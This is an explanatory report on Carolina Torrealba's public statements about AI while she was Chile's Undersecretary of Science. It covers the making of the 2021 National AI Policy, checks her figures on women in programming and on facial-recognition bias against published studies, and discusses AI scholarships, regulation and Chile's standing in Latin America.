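# Carolina Torrealba's public statements on AI ethics, talent and governance in Latin America

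## Who is Carolina Torrealba, and what was her part in Chile's AI policy?

Carolina Torrealba Ruiz-Tagle is a Chilean biologist and science administrator. She was Chile's first Undersecretary of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, the second-ranking post in the Ministry of Science, which runs the country's research policy. She served under President Sebastián Piñera until March 2022. During those years the ministry wrote Chile's first National AI Policy, a ten-year government strategy, and launched it in October 2021. At least two of Torrealba's public statements about AI date from that work, one from June 2020 and one from the launch, both quoted in press releases.

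### Career and office

Torrealba came to AI from outside the field. She took a biology degree in 2004 and a doctorate in cellular and molecular biology in 2010, both at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, according to the Cartier Women's Initiative's *Carolina Torrealba*, a short biography for a prize jury on which she sat. From 2011 to April 2018 she belonged to the executive committee of Fundación Ciencia & Vida, a private non-profit institute for the biological sciences, where she worked mostly outside the laboratory. When she left, the institute credited her with founding its publishing house and leading research on the history of Chilean science, which produced a book on the country's first experimental biologists (*Carolina Torrealba, Director of Communications and Special Projects*, 2018). In May 2018 she became executive director of the Millennium Science Initiative, a state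 programme that funds research centres. Since 2022 she has been vice-rector for research and doctorates at Universidad Andrés Bello (UNAB), a private university. She still held that post in August 2026, when the magazine The Clinic published García's interview *Carolina Torrealba, exsubsecretaria de Ciencia por Lincolao* (2026).

Torrealba was undersecretary in practice for a little over three years, and in law for two and a half. Piñera announced her appointment and that of the minister, Andrés Couve, on 17 December 2018, as The Santiago Times reported. The ministry barely existed then, and setting it up was one of the pair's main tasks in 2019, according to Dipres, the government's budget office: they had to create the undersecretariat, turn the old research council into a new funding agency, ANID, and open regional offices. Piñera and Couve signed the decree legally appointing her on 6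 September 2019, and it took effect on the 9th, according to the official gazette (Diario Oficial's *Nombra Subsecretaria de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación a doña Carolina Torrealba* (2019)). Her resignation took effect on 11 March 2022, the day Piñera's government left office (Diario Oficial's *Acepta renuncia al cargo de Subsecretaria de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2022)).

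A Chilean minister sits in the cabinet, signs decrees with the president and answers for the ministry's policy. Under the general law on state administration (Law 18.575), an undersecretary is the minister's immediate collaborator, manages the ministry internally, coordinates the public services attached to it and certifies its documents. Torrealba was the ministry's only undersecretary. Couve, the minister, was a cell biologist who had led an institute of biomedical neuroscience. He represented the ministry in public and was politically responsible for the AI policy.

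Torrealba's name appears at the foot of the decree that approved the AI policy only because, as undersecretary, she certified the copy as true. She did the same for the decree of her own appointment, and her successor, Carolina Gainza, did it for the decree that accepted Torrealba's resignation. Piñera and Couve signed the policy decree to approve it, but Torrealba's certification is not evidence of her views on AI.

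### How the ministry made the policy

Work on Chile's AI policy began before Torrealba formally took office as undersecretary. In the first half of 2019, officials from the Ministry of Science, the Ministry of Economy and the presidency's general secretariat compared other countries' published AI strategies. They also reviewed Chile's public services and found more than 30 AI projects in design or already running. They took the analysis to President Piñera, who asked the Ministry of Science for a national policy and an action plan. This account comes from the policy's own history of the process, in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). Piñera gave the mandate in August 2019, according to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the ministry's report on its later public consultation. Torrealba had already been designated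 undersecretary and formally started a few weeks later.

In September a Senate commission on future challenges, chaired by Senator Guido Girardi, added to the pressure by publishing Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019). A technical committee of academics had prepared the report, whose subtitle described a strategy as urgent. The academics argued that Chile had too few AI specialists to build national programmes for training new ones, and that workers would need help to change jobs as machines took over tasks. They also warned that data carry many of the biases of human decisions, so algorithms could discriminate against people. Several themes that Torrealba and the ministry later took up were therefore already being discussed when she took office.

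The same month, the ministry convened a committee of 12 experts from different disciplines to support the drafting. It then brought in two of the academics who had led the writing of the Senate document. It is unclear from the decree whether these two were among the 12 or brought the total to 14, though the ministry still gave the number as 12 at the launch two years later.

Andrea Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the Universidad de Concepción who sat on the expert committee, described how the work on the policy was divided in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*. A group managed by the ministry coordinated the work and wrote the policy, a committee drawn from several ministries took part, and the experts contributed ideas and reviewed the draft. Torrealba helped to lead the ministry that employed the writers, but neither Rodríguez's account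 nor the history in the decree mentions her or gives any reason to credit her with a particular passage or idea.

In 2020 the ministry opened the process to the public. It published a tentative table of contents and invited any person or organisation to contribute. It held meetings in every region of the country, 69 in total according to the decree, and another 70 groups organised themselves and sent in material. There were also 15 webinars on AI from the perspective of different disciplines. The session of 23 June 2020 dealt with AI and gender, and one of its two speakers, María Paz Hermosilla, was also on the expert committee. Torrealba's first known statement on AI is a quotation in the ministry's announcement of this session, which Mediabanco reprinted. Rodríguez wrote that the pandemic slowed the work and made it more likely that the state would lack the money to carry out the resulting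 policy.

The ministry then put a full draft to public consultation from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. It received 209 responses, which were not representative of Chile's population. Men sent 71.3% of them and women 21.1%. About half came from the Santiago metropolitan region and none from three other regions, and 59% of respondents held a master's degree or a doctorate. The ministry changed the text in response to the consultation. The draft had placed technological infrastructure ahead of talent development, which some respondents took to mean that equipment mattered more than people, so the ministry reversed the order. It also condensed six guiding principles into four.

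On 24 June 2021, the government's interministerial committee on science agreed to propose the policy to the president and oversee its execution. Piñera and Couve signed the decree approving it on 20 September. Couve presented the policy to the public on 28 October at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago, at an event in which Torrealba took part. The official gazette published the decree on 3 December.

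The policy has three parts, which the ministry called axes:

- **Enabling factors** are the things without which a country cannot develop or use AI at all: trained people, technological infrastructure and data.
- **Development and adoption** takes in research, technology transfer, new companies, and the use of AI by the state and by private firms.
- **Ethics, legal and regulatory aspects, and socioeconomic impacts** runs from privacy, consumer protection and intellectual property to gender and the labour market. The drafters themselves thought it probably the most mixed of the three.

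Each part has objectives for the ten years to 2031, and a separate Action Plan assigns measures, deadlines and responsible bodies, but compliance is voluntary. In *Finding possibilities to apply artificial intelligence in an existing research financing ecosystem*, Duran, who heads CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, called the policy "not a binding instrument" and expected this to make enforcement difficult. A later government updated the policy, and the decree approving the new version, *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), appeared in the Diario Oficial in January 2025.

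### How many people took part

The launch release, in the version Semanario Local printed, puts the total number of participants at more than 8,000, but Duran's later case study puts it at more than 1,300.

The breakdown in the decree explains most of the difference. More than 1,300 people answered the first open call for contributions, a further 400 attended the regional meetings, and more than 5,300 took part in the webinars. These add up to 7,000, which agrees with the "more than 7,000" that the ministry's consultation report gives for everything before the consultation. The 209 consultation responses bring the total to about 7,200. Duran's figure matches the number who answered the open call and very probably comes from there, although he presents it as the total for the whole two-year process.

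It is unclear from the sources where the remaining 800 or so participants were counted. The decree's preamble attributes more than 8,000 participants to the regional meetings, the self-convened meetings and the online seminars. The 70 self-convened groups, which have no separate line in the breakdown, could account for the difference if they averaged about 11 people each. But the consultation report includes those groups in its 7,000, and their members may already be among the 1,300 who answered the call.

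I would not rely heavily on any of the larger totals. About three-quarters of the 7,000 are webinar participants, and the ministry did not say whether someone who joined five webinars counted once or five times. Listening to an online talk is also much less involved than sending detailed comments on a draft, which 209 people and organisations did.

### The record of her statements

Torrealba's two statements on AI from her time in office are among a small number of public remarks, most of them about science in general. An undated note by SBBMCh points to a video interview in which she discussed the new ministry and the purpose of science. After leaving office, she gave a lecture on Chilean science policy at UNAB's Concepción campus, which the regional newspaper El Sur covered in *Dra. Carolina Torrealba* (2023). Her only later remarks on AI are in a UNAB (2026) release about a computing platform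 for researchers. Radio Antillanca and at least one other outlet carried the October 2021 launch quotation.

| Date | Occasion | Type of source | Subject | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Video interview on the new ministry | Interview, known from a short note | The purpose of science | SBBMCh |
| 22 June 2020 | Announcement of the AI and gender webinar | Quotation in a ministry release | AI, diversity and bias | Mediabanco |
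| 28 October 2021 | Launch of the National AI Policy | Quotation in a launch release | AI, data and social gaps | Semanario Local, Radio Antillanca |
| May 2023 | Lecture at UNAB, Concepción | Newspaper report of a speech | Science policy | El Sur |
| April 2026 | UNAB's AI research platform | Quotation in a university release | AI as a tool for research | UNAB |
| 23 August 2026 | Conversation with The Clinic | Interview | Science funding | García |

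The list has no signed column, and no interview about AI. The launch quotation may well come from a speech Torrealba gave at the observatory, but the release contains only a few lines of it.

Torrealba's statements on AI are easy to confuse with those of Carolina Gainza, who succeeded her as Undersecretary of Science in March 2022 and also spoke about the subject. For example, the CMM headline *Undersecretary of Science warns of “advances and dangers” of Artificial Intelligence* refers to Gainza.

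Quotations in a ministry's release are weak evidence of what an official personally thinks. Press officers often draft them for the official to approve, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the wording is the official's own. The ministry also picks the occasion and the subject, and nobody asks follow-up questions. In her interview with García, by contrast, Torrealba had to explain why she thought throwing out research with no immediate use could be one of the most damaging mistakes a country makes. She said a country needs at least a few people thinking in every field and training professionals in every region. She was also criticising the current ministry's funding changes, which no ministry would have put in its own release. A columnist faces no such questions either, but does choose the subject and take responsibility for the whole argument.

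The two AI quotations still show positions that Torrealba, as a public official, let the ministry publish under her name. Semanario Local and Radio Antillanca reprinted the same launch paragraph word for word, so they count as one source and add no further evidence. The first paragraph of the June 2020 release attributes Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to Google, so nobody checked the release very closely before it went out.

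## What did she say about ethics, bias and women in AI?

Torrealba made two statements on AI while in office, and only the one from June 2020 contains checkable factual claims. In the webinar release that Mediabanco reprinted, she said it was imperative that any progress take account of the diversity of Chile's population. She said that only 2% of the country's IT programmers were women, "which increases the bias of our AI". She also said that some facial recognition software makes errors on 35% of dark-skinned women, because the image collections it relies on show mainly adult men and light-skinned people.

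Bias here means algorithmic bias, in which a computer system produces systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. Her appeal to diversity is a value judgement that few people would dispute. The two numbers, and the two causes she attached to them, are factual claims and more open to dispute.

### How many women work in the field

The release gives no source for the 2%, and a search did not find one. The closest Chilean figure is 5%, the industry association's estimate of women's share of the information and communications technology sector. It appears in Radio Sol's *Gobierno lanza Política Nacional de Igualdad de Género*, an account of a later government event that Torrealba attended. Both figures could be right, since the sector also employs salespeople, accountants and managers, and programmers may be more heavily male than the rest. But women were 28% of students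 enrolled in science and engineering degrees in 2020. Even though many of those degrees do not lead to programming, 2% looks low enough to need a source.

Such figures also change meaning from one press release to the next. Another Mediabanco item attributes to the women's ministry the claim that only 5% of women work in technology. That is different from women's share of the sector, because if 5% of all women worked in technology, they could easily be half of its workforce. Torrealba's 2% may originally have referred to a narrower or broader group than IT programmers.

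Worldwide, about one in five people working in AI is a woman, according to Cenia's *Only one in five people doing science in artificial intelligence* (2023). The National AI Policy uses a similar number from the World Economic Forum, which found in 2018 that 78% of AI professionals were men. MinCiencia's most recent gender statistics for Chile are in its *Cuarta Radiografía de Género en Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2025), which covers scientific training, universities and research. None of the percentages above measures the share of women among people working on AI in Chile, but they all support Torrealba's broader point that women are a minority in the field, even if her own number is wrong.

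### Where the 35% came from

The 35% very probably comes from *Gender Shades*, an audit by two researchers in the United States (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

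These are the shares of each group whose gender the products got wrong:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women as men. Poor photographs do not explain the result. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits and members of many skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women there still ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%.

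Torrealba therefore named the right group and gave nearly the right figure, but the figure measured errors in gender classification, not facial recognition. Facial recognition compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. A program can be accurate at one task and not the other; it may mistake a woman for a man, for example, yet correctly match two photographs of her. Buolamwini and Gebru left facial recognition to future research. Torrealba also quoted the worst of three results, though she claimed only that software with that error rate existed, which was true of gender classifiers. None of the portraits in the audit came from Latin America, so it provides no error rate for Chileans.

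She blamed the training images, which goes further than the audit did. Unbalanced training data is the most plausible explanation, but it is an inference, because the three companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in that data, but they could not check. They did examine two public collections of test photographs, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Men were about three-quarters of the first collection and slightly under half of the second.

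The audit does strongly support her demand that developers consider the whole population, because an average can hide a very high error rate in a small group. If a system makes errors on 35% of a group that is 5% of its users, and on 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.7%. A buyer who sees only the overall rate will think the product works well.

Something similar happens with the real figures. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark that was one of the public collections, against 21.3% in the new collection. If IBM's product had been tested on IJB-A and its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, even though the product was no better.

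### How facial recognition does now

The 35% figure was already out of date by June 2020. A 2019 follow-up study found that the companies named in the audit had since updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a paper on bias in image generators, summarises that study and another from 2019 that would have been a better source for Torrealba. In the second study, the US standards agency, NIST, tested facial recognition itself and found that false positives, in which software wrongly matches two different people, were many times more common for some demographic groups than for others.

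The gap has persisted. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software that UK police use to compare a picture of a suspect with custody photographs. Police can set how close a resemblance must be before the software reports a match. At a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people, and Black women had a particularly high number of false matches. These percentages are not comparable with the 35%, because a wrong guess about gender and a false match with a suspect are different errors, and the second is far more serious for the person concerned.

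The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reported that the British interior ministry had admitted the technology was biased on some settings. The ministry said it had since bought a new algorithm without statistically significant bias. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that, even after the bias was known, police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased version because a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing.

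NIST's latest results, from September 2026, cover software that checks one photograph against another, as a phone or a border gate does. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the most accurate suppliers have changed but the demographic disparities persist. Torrealba's warning about facial recognition therefore remains more accurate than the number she gave for it.

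### Programmers or data?

Torrealba's comment mixes two explanations of bias: that the people who write the software are mostly men, and that the data it learns from leaves people out. Katherine Vergara, who spoke at the ministry's webinar, held the first view more firmly. She said in the same release that AI has no bias of its own and that programmers pass theirs on to it. Which explanation a government accepts will affect whether it trains and recruits more women or pays for better data.

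Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same job, which was to write a program that predicts how well people do in a mathematics test from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were students at a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

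- One group received training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were not a fair sample of the population.
- Another received data without that flaw.
- A third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unfair sample.

Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

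Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came, unexpectedly, from the engineers who received it working longer and responding more strongly to rewards for accuracy. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than those who had only been reminded.

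Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code, which is hard to reconcile with Torrealba's remark about the 2%. They did find an advantage in combining the work of men and women. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions left the mistakes in place. The mistakes in a man's and a woman's programs overlapped less and partly cancelled out when averaged, which is a good reason to have mixed teams.

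One experiment with one task cannot settle the question. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment is weak evidence about those groups. More importantly, the researchers had chosen the problem and the data before any engineer started. In a company, somebody has to decide what to build, whose photographs to collect and which groups to test, and a team's composition could matter a great deal at that stage. Cenia reports that two of its researchers, Claudia López and Gabriela Arriagada, attribute bias to a lack of diversity in the process of developing technology, which would include these decisions. Their view is reasonable, but they offered it as an opinion and the experiment did not test it.

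On this evidence, Torrealba was right about data in general but probably wrong to present the shortage of women programmers as a direct cause of bias. She could not have taken the experiment from the workshop where Cowgill and colleagues presented it, because the workshop took place six months after her comment.

### The launch statement and the policy

At the launch of the National AI Policy in October 2021, Torrealba returned to the subject without citing figures. She called for a new way of thinking about data science that would use data for the population's benefit and "close and not amplify the gaps" in Chilean society, as Semanario Local quoted her. She said the policy's purpose was to build an ethical position along with a path of concrete actions, to turn a dilemma into an opportunity for the country. She did not mention women, skin colour or facial recognition in the reported remarks,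 so the gaps she meant could be between men and women, rich and poor, or Santiago and the regions.

The government included this aspiration in the policy in much the same terms. The text published in the Diario Oficial has a principle of inclusive AI, under which AI must not discriminate and should help to reduce and close gaps. It names women, sexual minorities, indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and the poorest parts of the economy.

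The chapter on gender gives a more careful version of the argument in her June 2020 comment. It attributes many of AI's harmful effects to biases in the training data "and/or" the make-up of development teams, which leaves open how much each contributes. It reports that women make up one in four students enrolled in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that some facial recognition algorithms have more difficulty with women than with men, but it does not include the 2% or 35% figures.

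Its measures address both causes. The government promised to track women's participation in AI research and industry, to raise it to at least the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to promote affirmative action such as quotas or tie-break rules. It also promised a guide to building datasets with detailed breakdowns by group, and checks for gender discrimination throughout an AI system's life. The breakdowns can show when a system that performs well on average fails a particular group. They also require developers to hold more sensitive information about people, which the chapter acknowledges is a privacy risk.

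If Cowgill and colleagues are right, the work on data and testing will reduce bias in results more than the quotas will. Fair access to well-paid work can still justify the quotas, and it is a better argument than the one Torrealba gave.

Torrealba objected to facial recognition that works badly for some people. The policy's ethics chapter also lists a risk that her comment does not mention, surveillance by biometric recognition. Better accuracy does not reduce that risk, because a system that identifies everyone equally well is more useful to a government that wants to follow its citizens.

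Torrealba's ethical position is easy to find in the text, but her concrete actions are much harder to find. According to the launch release, the whole policy contained 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives. On ethics, however, the government mostly promised reviews of existing law, good-practice guides and recommendations on transparency and bias, which it might try out in risky areas. It planned firmer requirements for critical uses of AI in the public sector, but only recommendations for private companies, which a bank or an employer could ignore.

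### Freedom of thought

María Francisca Labbé Figueroa, a lawyer at the Universidad del Desarrollo, thought the policy left a more basic matter unresolved. Labbé Figueroa (2022), in *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes human beings as endowed with reason and conscience. If machines come to do people's thinking for them, she argued, people lose the quality on which their dignity rests. She did not reject the policy, which she called a first big step, but held that Chile still had to guarantee freedom of thought. To do so she wanted the constitution to recognise:

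- a right to free, good-quality internet access on equal terms;
- protection of digital identity;
- a right to education for life in a digital environment;
- the principle that both the state and AI serve the human person.

The policy addresses some of this. Its first principle puts people's well-being at the centre and requires unrestricted respect for human rights. It also promises to teach critical thinking about AI in schools and to extend high-quality internet connections, an objective that Labbé Figueroa herself lists. But these are government objectives, not rights that citizens could enforce, and a policy approved by decree could not have written them into the constitution. The ethics chapter names dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and freedom from arbitrary discrimination as the rights most obviously at risk. Her objection still holds on freedom of thought, which the chapter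 does not name.

The argument's weakness is that she never shows how AI would take away freedom of thought. She treats the policy's specific actions as beyond the scope of her article, and she identifies no use of AI in Chile that had stopped people thinking for themselves. She could have used the example of a system that decides what news people see, or one that pupils rely on to write their essays. The ministry could write measures against discrimination more easily because researchers had already counted the errors. Torrealba's two statements are about discrimination and social gaps, and neither mentions freedom of thought.

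## What did she and her ministry say about researchers, regulation and Chile's place in the region?

Torrealba gave no known interview and wrote no known column on AI researchers, AI regulation or Chile's regional standing while in office, so the positions below are the ministry's unless attributed to her. The closest she came was an interview with The Clinic, while she was undersecretary, about a dispute over Becas Chile, the state scholarships for postgraduate study abroad. The undated headline quotes her as saying that "interest groups" have access to a strong platform. The headline does not mention AI, but the scholarships were the ministry's main tool for training AI researchers.

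### Researchers

The ministry believed that Chile had far too few people able to do AI research. The policy text in the Diario Oficial put the number of people working in research and development at barely one per 1,000 workers, an eighth of the OECD average. It also cited an estimate from Talento Digital, a public-private training programme, that Chile was short of about 65,000 digital professionals a year. Neither figure is a count of people with doctorates.

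The policy's target was hard to check. The government wanted the number of people with a master's degree or doctorate in AI to reach at least the OECD average by 2031, but it gave no starting number. If Chile was as far behind in AI as in research generally, it would need eight times as many specialists within ten years, which means growth of about 23% a year. The ministry also recognised that training specialists would not be enough, because those who found no suitable work in Chile would probably leave.

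The Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (the Action Plan) lists measures for both training and jobs. According to the launch release printed by Semanario Local, public investment in its 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives would total 26 billion pesos, roughly 32 million US dollars at the time. That is an average of about 140 million pesos per initiative. The release gave no timeframe for the spending.

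The plan gives each of its 185 initiatives a status. The lowest, "recommendation", means that participants in the process had proposed the initiative but the public body that would have to carry it out had not agreed to do so. In the chapter on talent, 23 of the 35 initiatives were recommendations, ten were under way and two were finished.

The measures for people with research training, whom Chilean officials call advanced human capital, had this status at the launch:

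| Measure | Who was responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Direct foreign doctoral scholarships to AI | Ministry of Science, ANID | Under way since 2020 |
| Study whether to direct national postgraduate scholarships to AI | Ministry of Science | Under way since 2021 |
| Incentives for technology firms to take on doctoral students from AI research centres | Technology firms | Under way since 2021 |
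| A signed commitment to place researchers in Chilean companies | Ministries of Science and Economy | Recommendation |
| New schemes to support the hiring of AI researchers | Ministry of Science, Corfo (the state development agency) | Recommendation |
| Review of the existing hiring schemes | Ministry of Science, ANID, Corfo | Recommendation |

The launch release listed the scholarships and the hiring incentives together as parts of the plan. It gave no indication that most of the hiring measures still had no public body committed to them.

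In 2020 the ministry ran a pilot that reserved some foreign doctoral scholarships for "technological revolution and artificial intelligence", while cutting other support. ANID suspended that year's new calls for master's degrees and postdoctoral research abroad because of the pandemic, according to an agency statement carried by La Región Hoy. It also suspended its schemes for writing a thesis in industry and for placing researchers in companies. The statement did not list foreign doctorates among the suspensions.

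In October, Couve defended the decision to suspend all new Becas Chile calls for 2021 in El Mercurio de Antofagasta's *Hemos tenido problemas de comunicación, de confianza* (2020). He said he had chosen to protect research inside Chile, including national scholarships, which would stay at their 2020 level. He added that 16 of the 20 foreign universities most popular with Chilean students were completely closed. The more than 2,000 students already abroad would keep their funding. According to the interviewer, the news had hit scientists like a bomb. Torrealba's remark about interest groups was probably about this dispute.

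If the suspension went ahead as announced, there was no new call for the AI scholarships in 2021, the year the Action Plan listed them as under way. The plan promised only to evaluate how the pilot would continue. Couve had good reasons for a one-year suspension, and he called it temporary, but foreign scholarships did not regain their earlier importance. According to another headline in The Clinic, by 2024 the number of foreign doctorates had fallen in almost every field over six years, most sharply in literature, chemistry, veterinary science and design.

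Aisén Etcheverry, who became science minister in 2023, told La Tercera that Chile needed these scholarships less than it had 10 or 15 years earlier. She ran ANID when the ministry launched the 2021 policy, and she sat on the policy's expert committee.

Reserving scholarships for AI is also in some tension with Torrealba's view, in her 2026 interview, that every field needs at least a few people. The two are compatible while the budget grows, because AI can get extra places without taking any from other fields. When the total shrinks, reserving places for AI leaves fewer for fields such as chemistry. There is no evidence that the pilot caused the falls in other fields, and it was probably too small to do so.

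The more serious problem was jobs. Scholarship coverage among people taking doctorates rose from 7% before 1995 to 84% between 2015 and 2019, according to ANID data in a DIPRES programme sheet. According to the same sheet, 54% of doctorate holders see no career structure in science and innovation. In another sheet, DIPRES puts the share of doctorate graduates who work in companies, rather than universities or the state, at 6.8%. Its figures for women (2.7%) and men (4.7%) neither add up to 6.8% nor average it, so the only reliable finding is that few graduates work in companies. These figures cover all subjects, and AI graduates may well find work in companies more easily than historians do.

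Chile was therefore already paying for most doctorates, and few of the graduates went into business. On these numbers, the Action Plan had its priorities backwards. Its firmest measure for researchers was to train more of them, while its measures to get companies to hire them were mostly suggestions.

Companies hired so few researchers partly because they had little use for them. The 2021 policy cited an official survey in which only 2.2% of firms analysed data at all. In May 2024, Etcheverry said that 24% of microenterprises, 30% of small and medium-sized firms and 35% of large ones were adopting AI, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024). The survey figure measures data analysis and Etcheverry's figures measure AI adoption, and ChatGPT was released in between. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers counts as an adopter, but it has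 no job for someone with a doctorate in computer science.

CENIA, Chile's national AI research centre, began work in 2021 with funding from ANID, while Torrealba was still in office. The Action Plan also recommended a Millennium Institute for AI, which would have come under the programme she once directed, but nobody had confirmed it by the launch.

The southern region of Biobío later gained a doctorate in AI, which Castro Gallastegui, a regional representative of the ministry, described as the first in Spanish America. El Sur's *No podemos esperar que la inteligencia artificial sea perfecta* (2024), an interview about what is very probably the same programme, lists strengthening the region's own advanced human capital as one of the programme's main aims. The interviewee pointed out that a supercomputer also requires people who know how to connect and configure it. A doctorate in Chile also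 reduces the need to send people abroad, which supports Etcheverry's view of the scholarships.

### Regulation

The ministry wanted rules for AI but was wary of having too many. It wrote in its policy that Latin American countries such as Chile were particularly late in regulating AI, and that the delay created uncertainty for anyone who wanted to research, invest in or adopt the technology. On this view, protection and innovation need not conflict, because a company that knows the rules can plan for them. The policy's objective was to create regulatory certainty so that AI could develop while respecting fundamental rights.

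On specific rules, the ministry tended to favour innovation. It promised a flexible framework and an ecosystem that was "not over-regulated". It argued that acts of Congress are slow to change, so it preferred good-practice guides, voluntary agreements with companies and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The main exception was personal data, where the ministry backed a reform of Chile's privacy law that would draw on the European Union's data protection regulation.

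According to the Action Plan, ministries had agreed to carry out some of these ideas. The Ministry of Science had confirmed a periodic review of existing regulation and a working group to sort AI applications by how critical they were and decide how to control each class, through self-regulation or a bill. The Ministry of Economy had confirmed the sandboxes. A body to supervise AI systems throughout their life was only a recommendation, as was deciding which applications needed evaluation before and after use.

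Chile would therefore have had a list of critical applications but nobody responsible for inspecting them. This was defensible in 2021, since no country had much experience regulating AI and a bad law would have been hard to undo. But it left people harmed by an AI system with only the protection older laws gave them.

Torrealba contributed little to this debate. At the launch she spoke of an ethical position and concrete actions, which are compatible with a strict law, a voluntary code or no new rules.

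The next government moved towards binding rules. About a month after taking office in 2023, Etcheverry reconvened the 2021 expert group, with some new members, to plan a response to tools such as ChatGPT. "Fear is tackled with knowledge", she said in a release carried by Mediabanco. Gainza, Torrealba's successor, co-chaired the meeting.

The updated policy followed in May 2024. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that it contained 177 actions, about a hundred of them due before President Gabriel Boric's term ended in 2026, and that 14 ministries would review progress twice a year. The 2021 plan had slightly more actions, but no one was willing to take responsibility for many of them. Setting deadlines within the government's own term and reviewing progress regularly were improvements, though a government can meet its deadlines by choosing easy actions.

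In the same year Boric's government sent Congress the AI bill, which classified systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. The version it introduced had four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the bill would ban these systems.
- **High risk:** developers and users would have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human supervision.
- **Limited risk:** people would have to be told that they were dealing with AI.
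- **No evident risk:** the bill would add no particular duties.

The European bans illustrate what the top level means in practice. Slides published by the Chilean business institute ICARE (Atkinson, 2024) list several banned practices, including collecting facial images from the web or security cameras, recognising emotions at work or in schools, and scoring people on their social behaviour.

The ministry's 2021 argument partly supports the bill. If uncertainty holds back investment, a law reduces that uncertainty more than guides that the next minister can withdraw. Classifying applications also lets the state concentrate on those that can deprive someone of a job or their liberty, and leave film recommendations alone. Couve and Torrealba's ministry had already agreed to sort applications by how critical they were, so the main change was that companies would have legal duties.

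In his slides, John Atkinson doubted that anyone could classify the risks well. He listed five problems: AI is complex and changes fast, its risks are ambiguous, systems affect one another in complicated ways, classification raises ethical and social difficulties, and classification can create false security. He gave these as headings, without examples. One example would be a face-matching program that can either unlock a phone or search a crowd for a suspect, so a regulator has to classify each use and not just the software. False security is perhaps the most worrying problem, because a company whose product is placed in a low-risk category has less reason to keep checking it.

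These are good reasons to revise the categories often and judge systems by their use, but weaker reasons to have no categories. Without categories, a regulator must treat every system alike or decide case by case, which would give companies even less certainty.

### Chile's place in the region

The ministry said it aimed to make Chile the leading country in AI in Latin America and the Caribbean within a decade, to pass the OECD average on various AI indicators, and to make Chile a technological hub for the southern hemisphere. In 2019, before the policy, the national innovation council, an advisory body, had proposed making Chile a world centre for data science. The updated policy in the Diario Oficial (2025) still cites that proposal.

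Chile was not the first country in the region to present a national AI strategy. The launch release named Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia as countries that had recently presented theirs, and described Chile as joining them. Castro Gallastegui later called Chile a pioneer in Latin America, which may have been fair for the Biobío doctorate but was not true of the national strategy.

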